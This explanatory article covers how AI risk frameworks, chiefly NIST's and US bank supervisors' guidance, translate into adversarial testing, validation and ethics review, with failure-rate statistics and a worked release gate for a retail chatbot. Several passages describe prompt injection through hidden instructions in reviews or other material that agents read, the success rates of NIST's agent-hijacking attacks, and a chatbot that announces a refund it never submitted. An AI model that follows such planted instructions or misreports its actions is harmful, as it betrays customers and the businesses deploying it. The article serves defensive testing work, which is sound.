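# Adversarial testing, model validation and ethics review: what AI risk frameworks require of engineers

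## The three demands and the terms they use

An AI risk framework is a text that sets out how an organisation should find, measure and limit the harm its AI systems can do. Governments, regulators, standards bodies and companies write them. They differ a good deal in scope and legal force, but most include the same three demands. Engineers should attack the system before an outsider does, they should check with evidence that it suits its purpose, and someone should examine how it affects people. These are usually called adversarial testing, model validation and ethics review. A typical framework states the required outcome and leaves the engineer to choose the test, the data, the pass mark and the form of the record.

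### One model, three questions

A model that scores loan applications is a convenient example because banks have used such models for decades. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued examination guidance on credit scoring in 1997 and withdrew it in April 2026 with its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bank gives the model an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the model estimates the chance that the applicant will default. The bank lends if the estimate is below a cut-off.

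Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system fail, using inputs or conditions chosen by someone acting as an opponent. An engineer might do this by writing a script that nudges the income field up and down. The risk is real use of the same method, since a broker who submits hundreds of applications will learn which entries change the score and can coach clients accordingly. Red teaming is adversarial testing run as an exercise with a stated goal and scope, by people, automated tools or both. For example, a hired team might have two weeks to get fictitious borrowers approved.

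Engineers separately assess whether the model is fit for its use, and they do this in two parts. Verification checks that they built the system to its specification, for example, that the code applies the documented formula and rejects an application with a missing field. Validation checks, with evidence, that the model suits its intended use, and is preferably done by people who did not build it. For the loan model, this means comparing predicted defaults with what borrowers actually did. The comparison is incomplete because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model can pass verification and fail validation, for instance when its specification assumed borrowers from a boom and the bank now lends in a recession.

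Ethics review is a structured examination of whom a system may harm or treat unfairly, and of whether anyone should build or use it. In law and government policy, it usually takes the form of a written impact assessment. A model that reads loan applicants' phone contacts might predict default very well, and a bank might still decide that it should not read them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes an early "go/no-go decision" of this kind in its voluntary framework (*AI RMF Core*, 2023). Testing and evaluation can inform such a decision, but NIST acknowledges in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, that they may never fully resolve some heavily debated ethical issues.

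### Words that change meaning between fields

"Validation" causes the most confusion. A machine-learning engineer commonly splits the available data into training, validation and test sets, then tunes the model by training many versions on the training set and keeping the one that scores best on the validation set. That score overstates how well the chosen version performs, because among fifty candidates some will do well on the validation set partly by luck.

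Regulators mean something else by "validation". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses the difference in a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The device regulation it cites defines validation as confirmation, through "objective evidence", that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. The FDA asks manufacturers not to use the word for training and tuning. Bank supervisors use it even more broadly. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation covers whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie, and it continues after the model goes live. So an engineer who tells a supervisor "we validated it", and means a validation set, has described a step in building the model without giving evidence that it is fit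 for use.

"Red teaming" is used no more consistently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to adversarial testing, jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) and related methods. The glossary to a NIST pilot evaluation (2025) reserves it for work by human testers. NIST's outline acknowledges that some common uses in AI conflict with each other and with usage in other fields. The same outline defines testing as a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, which fits scripted attacks well but improvised human attacks rather badly. These definitions are not settled, and in August 2026 NIST was still inviting comments, in its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

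### From voluntary advice to law

How much any of these demands weighs on an engineer's employer depends on the kind of text that contains it.

NIST's framework is voluntary, which means an organisation can adopt all, some or none of it without penalty from NIST. An organisation that ignores it may still lose business, since customers can require it in a contract.

Supervisory guidance creates no duty itself, but it comes from a body that has power over the employer. The Federal Reserve and its fellow bank supervisors wrote in April 2026 that non-compliance with their model guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they kept the right to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk, which the guidance aims to prevent. Similarly, the FDA uses "should" to mark a recommendation, and a manufacturer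 may take another route if it satisfies the statutes and regulations.

A technical standard is a specification that a committee of companies, agencies and experts has agreed on. NIST intends to give its testing draft to the committee that represents the United States in the relevant international body, and will then have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. Companies may ignore the finished standard unless a law adopts it. For example, an FDA rule effective 2 February 2026 makes ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management of medical devices, mandatory by incorporating it into the US device regulations.

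A code of practice is more closely tied to the law, because it describes a way to meet duties that a statute already imposes. Developers of general-purpose AI models in the European Union may decline to sign the code that accompanies the EU AI Act, but they must then show by other means that they meet their duties under the Act.

Depending on the statute, an authority enforcing a binding law can fine the employer, refuse it permission to sell, or order a product off the market. But a binding law can be less precise than a voluntary standard. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness without giving a number, while a voluntary standard may specify a procedure in detail.

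### From requirement to record

Whether or not the text is binding, an engineer has to turn its wording into a decision that someone else can check. Suppose a rule requires the loan model to resist manipulation by applicants. "Resist manipulation" is too vague to test, so the engineer picks a measurable property, such as the share of bad applications that a coached applicant could get approved by changing only entries the bank does not check. A tester might take 400 past applications that the model refuses and that ended in default, alter up to three unchecked entries in each, and resubmit them. Before the test, the bank also needs to set an acceptance threshold, such as 2%, that decides whether the model passes.

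The decision comes at a release gate, a point in development that the system may not go beyond until it passes named tests or a responsible person signs an exception. The Federal Reserve describes a looser version, in which validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need may use the model before validation if it gives closer attention to the model's limits, informs the people concerned and adds controls such as restrictions on use. The record must include the model version, the data, the testers, the result, any exception and whatever the test could not measure.

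Most mistakes happen early, in the step from requirement to property. NIST gives the example of an organisation that equates a system's security with the security of its model, so its findings leave out the surrounding infrastructure. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an evaluator could define undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", which would be precise but have nothing to do with safety. An ethics review may have no adequate property to measure, in which case reviewers get from requirement to decision by argument. They should still keep a record, since NIST's framework calls on organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure.

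### What a test result can support

Suppose 4 of the 400 altered applications are approved. The estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, which is 4/400, or 1%. Another 400 applications would probably give a slightly different figure, so the estimate needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is a common choice for small counts, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. The interval's upper end is the failure rate at which 4 or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which 4 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time.

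For 4 failures in 400 trials, the interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The model passes if the bank compares its 2% threshold with the estimate of 1%, but fails if the bank uses the upper end of the interval, so whoever writes the threshold has to specify which number applies. With 10 failures in 1,000 trials, the estimate would still be 1%, but the upper end would fall to 1.8% and the model would pass either way.

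A test with no failures needs special care because some ordinary methods then return an interval from zero to zero, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out. The rule of three instead gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the probability that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) gives this derivation. Surgeons have long had the same problem with operations that have not yet gone wrong, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to them for samples above 30.

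| Clean independent trials | Rule of three | Exact one-sided 95% bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.030% | 0.037% |

A system that has no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million applications a year. This bound also applies only to the population the trials came from. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the larger population of similar questions. Estimates for the larger population have a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

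The rarer a failure is, the less a clean test result shows about its rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this effect for a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. A clean run shifts the odds towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14, but towards 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not double the odds in favour of a rate half as high. Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size are adequate for common harms, but that evidence for the absence of very rare ones has to come from other sources.

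### Why an opponent breaks the rule

According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the rule of three requires independent trials and a constant chance of failure. An opponent's attempts meet neither condition. Suppose the loan model wrongly approves one possible application in a million. Random testing will almost never find it, but a broker who works out the pattern can submit it every day, and the model will fail close to 100% of the time. Each refusal also gives the broker information for the next attempt.

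Even an attacker who learns nothing from earlier attempts is more likely to succeed by making more of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At the 1% success rate that 300 clean trials could not rule out, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A determined attacker can succeed far more often than a fixed test suggests. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports experiments from January 2025 on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Against agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then used one set of tasks to develop attacks for the same model, and these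 succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. In a separate trial of five malicious tasks, making 25 attempts at each task instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every task had had the same 57% chance of success and the attempts had been independent, the result would have been almost 100%, so the chance of success must have differed widely between tasks. That model is now old, but newer ones are still vulnerable. In a later public competition, participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

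These figures are attack success rates, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the failure under test. As Kaur argues, such a rate depends on the attack procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model. This is a reason to value skilled red teaming as well as to distrust naive counting. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful campaign of this kind would provide as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark aimed at a 0.1% harm rate. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate. For a real team of attackers, these two rates are hard to determine.

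Comparisons between systems have the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a careless comparison of attack success rates to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. If one developer counts an attack as successful when any of 25 attempts works and another allows a single attempt, the weaker system may have the lower attack success rate. The record of an adversarial test therefore has to include what the attackers knew, how many attempts they had and what counted as success, because a reader cannot interpret the percentage without them.

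## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework in practice

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) contains 72 short statements of outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories. It cannot specify the test that a hospital, a bank or a games company should run, because it has to suit organisations of every size and in every sector.

### Four functions

NIST groups the outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Consider an online retailer that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about orders, deliveries and refunds.

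Under govern, the retailer assigns responsibilities, writes policies, trains staff and makes its executives answerable for decisions about AI risk. Under map, it works out what the chatbot is for, who will use it, which laws apply, which parts come from suppliers and who could be harmed. It also records its risk tolerance (how much risk it will accept). Under measure, it tests the chatbot before release and during operation. Under manage, it uses the results to decide whether to go ahead, which risks to treat first, and how to switch the chatbot off if it doesn't work as intended.

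NIST expects most users to start with the map function once they have a governance structure, though it does not intend the framework as a checklist or a fixed sequence. The order still matters for testing because several outcomes under measure cover only risks "as identified in the map function". If nobody at the retailer considers that a customer might try to read another customer's order, the security evaluation can be documented as complete without testing for it.

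### The outcomes that call for tests

Seven of the 22 subcategories under measure bear most directly on an engineer who plans tests. Each leaves the retailer with decisions to make.

| Subcategory | Outcome, in brief | What the retailer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.3 | Internal experts who are not front-line developers, or independent assessors, take part in regular assessments | Who they are, how often they look, whether they can stop a release |
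| Measure 2.1 | Documentation covers test sets, metrics and tools | Which customer questions to include and how to score the answers |
| Measure 2.3 | Tests show performance in conditions similar to deployment | How closely to imitate real spelling, languages and traffic |
| Measure 2.5 | The system is valid and reliable, with documented limits | What share of correct answers makes it fit for use |
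| Measure 2.6 | The system is safe, fails safely and stays within the risk tolerance | What counts as harm and how much is tolerable |
| Measure 2.7 | An evaluation covers security and resilience | Which attackers, which attacks, how many attempts |
| Measure 2.11 | An evaluation covers fairness and bias | Which groups to compare and which differences matter |

None of these outcomes specifies a numerical threshold or a named test. Measure 2.6 comes closest, because it requires the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself under Map 1.5. The wording on security and fairness is weaker still. A retailer that tests its chatbot for bias, finds a lot and documents the result has achieved Measure 2.11. The retailer decides separately, under Manage 1.1, whether to release the chatbot.

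The outcome on independent review is also easy to meet, since a colleague from another team qualifies. NIST says that independent review can reduce bias and conflicts of interest, and it asks for test results to include measures of uncertainty. Measure 2.13 also calls for evaluating whether the tests and metrics themselves work. This is a sensible safeguard against bad tests, but NIST again states the outcome without specifying a method for achieving it.

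### Red teaming in the generative AI profile

In July 2024 NIST published NIST AI 600-1, a profile that applies the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code and other content. NIST AI 600-1 describes 12 risks that such systems create or make worse, including confident false statements, leaks of personal data and help with cyberattacks. It suggests actions under the framework's existing subcategories. One suggestion under Measure 2.7 is red teaming against attacks such as prompt injection (instructions that an attacker inserts into text the model reads), data poisoning (tampering with training data) and theft of the model.

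This is more specific than the framework, but the engineer still has to design the exercise. In the profile, NIST describes red teaming as an evolving practice. A team may consist of members of the public, subject experts, both, or people working with AI tools, and NIST notes that the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise. It also advises organisations to analyse the findings further before using them in decisions. The profile gives no minimum team size, number of attempts or acceptable attack success rate.

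The profile warns that current methods of testing before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the conditions of use. A chatbot can do well on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and still fail with customers who ask vague questions or change their minds halfway through.

### The ARIA pilot

NIST tried a broader approach in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, launched in May 2024. In its *ARIA Design Document*, NIST used the profile's list of risks as the starting point for testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025).

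The applications worked on three everyday tasks. TV Spoilers required a chatbot to discuss a series without giving away the plot, Meal Planner required it to respect dietary restrictions and other preferences, and Pathfinder required accurate travel information. NIST's instructions to red teamers explained that each task stood in for a more serious risk. Spoilers represented private, proprietary or dangerous information, so red teamers could practise extracting secrets without putting real ones at risk. A recipe unsuitable for someone's diet represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and a fictional landmark represented false information stated confidently.

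NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- Model testing used a fixed script of prompts to check whether an application could do its job. The Meal Planner script asked for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, then changed the request to suit a vegetarian, a $50 budget, a nut allergy and coeliac disease.
- In red teaming, people tried to break the application's guardrails, the rules on what it may and may not tell a user. One suggested target was driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.
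- In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a trip, for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire.

The third level, field testing, is needed because red teaming cannot show whether a harmful behaviour occurs in regular use, as NIST noted in a 2024 overview of the programme. NIST envisaged field tests with several thousand people. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilot had 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, so it could try out the method but could provide little evidence about the public.

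NIST counted a guardrail violation whenever an application released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. Counting both matters because a chatbot that refused every question would never leak anything but would be useless.

**How NIST combined the results.** Seven annotators read 508 dialogues and answered set questions about them, such as whether the application had violated a guardrail. NIST converted these answers and the testers' questionnaire responses to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. It then combined the scores in what Greenberg and colleagues call a measurement tree. The individual answers are at the bottom, and each point above them summarises the points below it.

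For Meal Planner, annotators' ratings of the scripted dialogues averaged 9.00 for basic functionality, 7.00 for response quality, 5.33 for guardrail violations, and 4.24 and 5.95 for two questions about usefulness. The model-testing score is the mean of these five averages, 6.30. For red teaming, NIST averaged the annotators' score of 3.74 with the red teamers' score of 3.05 to get 3.39. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores, so one bad level is enough to raise it.

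| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because each had a different task and the scores have no measure of uncertainty. Comparing scores within each row is more useful. A different level produced the highest score for each application, and an evaluator who had run only the script would have found very little wrong with application A.

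The high score for application C is harder to interpret. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the application may handle single scripted prompts poorly, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning. They also note that the high scores came from small samples. The overall score also depends on NIST's choice to take the highest of the three levels. Averaging them would have given about 4.2.

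In the pilot, testers and annotators made more favourable than unfavourable judgements overall. The recurring problems were unnatural dialogue, superfluous information and guardrail violations. The finding on superfluous information needs caution, because its field-testing scores were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for three applications doing different tasks. Such similar scores suggest that the question hardly distinguished between applications. Two annotators supplied all the judgements in that category.

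Annotators had trouble even with the yes-or-no guardrail question. Of their 741 initial answers, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 (15%) were "unable to determine". A second tally, of calibrated judgements, had 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Neither tally gives an attack success rate, since both mix ordinary use and scripted prompts with attacks. They do show that a team needs to agree on what counts as a failure before it measures how often failures occur.

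Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number often isn't enough to describe how well an AI system performs (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). A reader of the tree can at least trace the overall score back to the answers behind it. NIST does not offer that score as a pass mark, and its *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for oversight or certification. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

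### A release gate for a customer-service chatbot

The retailer's engineers now have to address Measure 2.7, which covers "security and resilience". Suppose the chatbot runs on a supplier's language model and can look up orders, read product reviews and submit refunds, which a clerk then approves or rejects. The following is one reasonable way to apply the measure when deciding whether to release the chatbot.

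The engineers first list who might attack the chatbot, by what route and for what purpose. They can draw on *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft NIST report (Hamin, 2026) that classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on agents, so it is relevant to a chatbot that can submit refunds. The engineers could also use a preliminary NIST profile from December 2025, described in National Law Review, on the cybersecurity risks that AI introduces.

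| Attacker and route | Aim | What counts as success | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer typing in the chat | See another customer's order | Data from another account appears in a reply | 0 of 250 attacks |
| An outsider hiding instructions in a product review | Make the chatbot act for the outsider | The chatbot uses a tool without the customer's request | 0 of 250 attacks |
| A customer arguing for a refund | Get money that the policy does not allow | The chatbot submits the refund to the clerk | At most 5 of 250 attacks |
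| A script sending very long messages | Slow the service down | An ordinary customer waits more than 10 seconds | None in a one-hour run |

The fourth threat is there because Measure 2.7 covers resilience as well as security.

For each of the first three threats, the engineers assemble a suite of 250 attacks. They run each attack four times, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time and a real attacker can try again. They count an attack as successful if any run succeeds. This produces 1,000 replies per threat, but the sample size is still 250, because repeating an attack reveals little about attacks that nobody has written yet. If the 250 attacks are rewordings of ten ideas, the effective sample size is closer to ten.

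Engineers can make scoring easier by creating fictitious customers whose names and addresses appear nowhere else, so that a simple text search will catch most leaks. A search will miss an address that the chatbot has translated or spelled backwards, so someone should also read a sample of the replies. For refunds and other actions, the log of the chatbot's tool use is better evidence than its replies, because a chatbot can announce a refund that it never submitted.

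Open-source tools can do some of this work. NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT both send attack prompts to language models and help score the responses. In July 2024, NIST released a free tool, Dioptra, to help developers and users measure how certain attacks degrade a system's performance. General tools aren't designed around the retailer's refund policy, so the engineers have to write the attacks that target it themselves.

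The limits in the table should follow from the risk tolerance that the retailer recorded under Map 1.5. A clerk checks every refund, so a successful attack mostly wastes the clerk's time, and the retailer decides to tolerate a success rate of up to 5%. With 5 successful attacks out of 250, the estimated rate is 2% and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 4.6%. With 6, the upper end of the interval exceeds 5%, so the chatbot fails.

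A leak of personal data is more serious, and the test cannot rule it out. Even if 250 independent attacks all fail, the success rate could still be about 1.2% by the rule of three. At that rate, someone who tried 100 different attacks would have a 70% chance of at least one success. The retailer should therefore not rely on the model to refuse. It can build the order database to return only the logged-in customer's records, whatever the chatbot requests. The attack suite then mainly tests this restriction, which is much easier to verify than a language model's good behaviour.

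The suite runs automatically whenever someone proposes a release, which here means any change to the model, its standing instructions, the documents it reads or the tools it can use. Any of these changes can introduce a vulnerability. The company's software pipeline starts a copy of the chatbot with the fictitious accounts, runs the attacks and blocks the release if any count exceeds its threshold. The supplier may also update the model when the retailer has changed nothing, so the engineers can lock the model version where the supplier allows it and also run the suite every night.

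A fixed suite of attacks becomes less useful over time because developers will block the ones that succeeded last time, and the score can fall to zero while similar attacks still work. In the NIST experiments on hijacked agents, newly developed attacks succeeded far more often than the strongest existing one. The retailer should keep some attacks hidden from the developers and have people who did not build the chatbot write new ones, perhaps every three months. Involving them also helps meet Measure 1.3.

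Suppose the chatbot has been quoting an old returns policy, and the release that corrects it fails the refund test with 8 successes in 250. The retailer may have good reason not to wait. Govern 2.3 of the framework makes executives responsible for such decisions, so an executive, not the engineer who wants to ship the correction, should sign the exception. It should state the failed test, the reason for the urgency, the temporary safeguard and an expiry date, because an exception without one tends to become the new threshold. Here, the safeguard could be to turn off the refund tool for 14 days and let the chatbot answer questions only.

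For each run, the pipeline saves the exact versions of the model, instructions, documents, attack suite and scoring code, plus the model's settings, every reply and the tool-use log. A reviewer can then rescore old replies if the scoring turns out to be wrong, or check whether a newly discovered attack would have worked on last month's version. The file must also name the person who approved the release and list the remaining risks, which Manage 1.4 requires the retailer to document.

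All of this covers one subcategory out of 72. A small company could not do this much work for every subcategory, which is a reason to start with the most serious risks, as Measure 1.1 suggests.

### Does a voluntary outcome invite paperwork?

Another retailer could try ten attack prompts, write a two-page memo and claim to meet the same subcategory, since both companies would have evaluated and documented their chatbots' security. The framework sets no minimum test and NIST does not inspect anyone's work, so a customer who hears that a supplier "follows the NIST framework" learns very little about the supplier's chatbot. Companies under pressure will often choose the cheaper evaluation. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, warns that completing a process is different from understanding an evaluation.

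The usual argument against requiring fixed tests is that they go out of date. NIST says it is leaving specific methods out of its planned testing standard because AI and the ways of testing it are changing rapidly. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, praised NIST for choosing this approach over mandatory methods. Its support is unsurprising, since its members include leading AI developers, who would have to comply with any mandatory test. But the argument does not depend on their interests, because a list of attacks from 2023 would contain little about agents, and a published test can end up in a model's training data.

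Testing models on data they have not seen can slow this ageing, and NIST launched a programme to do this in July 2026. PYMNTS contrasts the approach with conventional public benchmarks in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it will not help the retailer soon (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Tests on hidden data also cannot cover attacks that nobody has invented. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security (NIST, 2026).

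The reply is convincing about the content of tests, but it does not justify vagueness about the rest. A framework could require an organisation to set its threshold before testing, report the number of attempts, use some attacks that the developers have not seen and keep the model's responses for a fixed period. New attacks would not make these rules out of date, and the ten-prompt memo would fail most of them. China has gone further and prescribed pass rates for chatbots, which makes compliance easier to check and gives developers a fixed target to train towards.

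### Testing duties for federal agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made some of these practices compulsory for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A model that helps decide who receives a government benefit would normally qualify.

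An agency has to test a high-impact system before using it, in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the agency bought the system and cannot see the code or data, it may test the system by sending queries and examining the outputs. The agency also has to complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and the findings of an independent reviewer within the agency. An official then signs to accept the risk.

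Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. OMB let agencies choose the tests and thresholds, much as NIST lets companies choose theirs, but an agency that misses a required test or signature is in breach of a directive. An agency can still write a poor assessment, but skipping one requires a formal decision that someone has to justify.

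### A framework under revision

Version 1.0 was still the current text in autumn 2026, and NIST was working on a revision. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Govern 3 is the clearest candidate for change because it gives priority to workforce diversity, equity and inclusion in managing AI risk. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, uses none of the listed terms, so the instruction does not obviously require its removal. It is one of the few outcomes that connect testing with ethics review, so changing or removing it would affect engineers who rely on the framework to justify that work.

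NIST has published more detailed guidance in separate documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, introduces a draft that shows technical staff how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective. In a companion report on statistics, NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks and showed how to estimate the difficulty of individual questions and the sources of variation in scores. These methods would help the retailer measure how often its chatbot answers correctly.

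The TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 is closer to what the retailer's engineers did for Measure 2.7. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

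Guidance on attacks is at an earlier stage. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, excludes red teaming from its best-practice document on evaluations, even where the attacks are automated. The taxonomy that can help with a threat list is open for comment until 18 December 2026, and it names attacks but does not specify how many to try. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft from 24 November, covers a different problem, which is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term NIST's newest drafts use in place of "AI".

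An engineer who starts now can therefore expect the framework's wording and numbering to change before the tests do. The retailer can file its evidence by threat and release, with the subcategory numbers as labels. When the revised framework appears, the retailer will have to replace the labels and check for new outcomes, but it can keep the attack suite and the records.

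## Model validation in US banks

US bank supervisors asked for checks on models long before NIST wrote its framework. The OCC published guidance on model validation in May 2000. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the much broader *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covers the development, use, validation and governance of models. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it.

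On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, replaced the earlier guidance with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. Validators had drawn much of their authority from the old text, so the new wording affects what they can insist on.

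### How validation became a profession

Under the 2011 guidance, validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. They should have technical skills, knowledge of the line of business, and explicit authority to challenge developers and report findings to senior people. The agencies also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their validations.

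To meet these expectations, a large bank needed permanent validation staff with their own managers, rather than developers checking each other's work in their spare time. The guidance led to substantial spending on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts. However, the agencies wrote in 2011 that many of the activities they described were already common in the industry.

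These validators work for the bank whose models they check, unlike the outside evaluators who test some frontier AI models. Their independence therefore depends on who sets their pay and who can overrule them. In 2011, the agencies accepted that developers might do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks.

### What changed in April 2026

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
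|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce quantitative estimates | A "complex" method of this kind, without the word "mathematical"; simple arithmetic, fixed rules, and generative and agentic AI are outside the scope |
| Independence | Validators generally do not build or use the model and have no stake in the result | Enough independence to stay objective; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
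| Frequency | A review of every model at least once a year, and full validation at some fixed interval as good practice | No interval; timing depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Size of bank | All banks, with effort in proportion to their use of models | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk |
| Force | Supervisory expectations, mostly worded as "should" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance; action still possible against unsafe or unsound practices and violations of law |

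The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies now exclude simple spreadsheet calculations from their definition of a model, although in 2011 the agencies warned that user-built spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk. A spreadsheet that sets credit limits at a fixed multiple of income could therefore drop out of a bank's model programme, however much lending depends on it.

They also narrowed the meaning of "model risk", which in 2011 covered adverse consequences of several kinds, including poor decisions and damage to a bank's reputation, but in 2026 covers only adverse financial consequences. Suppose a model refuses creditworthy applicants from one small town. The bank loses little money, so a validator who applies the new definition literally may rank the error as minor. Lending discrimination is still illegal under other laws, but a lawyer or compliance officer may have to raise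 the problem.

The yearly review in the old guidance could simply confirm that earlier validation work was still sufficient. Many people misread it as a full validation every year, and before the OCC replaced the guidance, it had to clarify that community banks did not need annual validations. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that examiners would not criticise such a bank solely for how often it validated, if its approach suited its risks. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, from the consultancy Patomak, lists the annual review among the deletions, along with the term "model owner" and the explicit duties of boards.

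The 2011 guidance has no asset threshold. The FDIC added one of $1 billion when it adopted the guidance in 2017, and Orrick uses that as the old figure when it compares it with the new $30 billion threshold.

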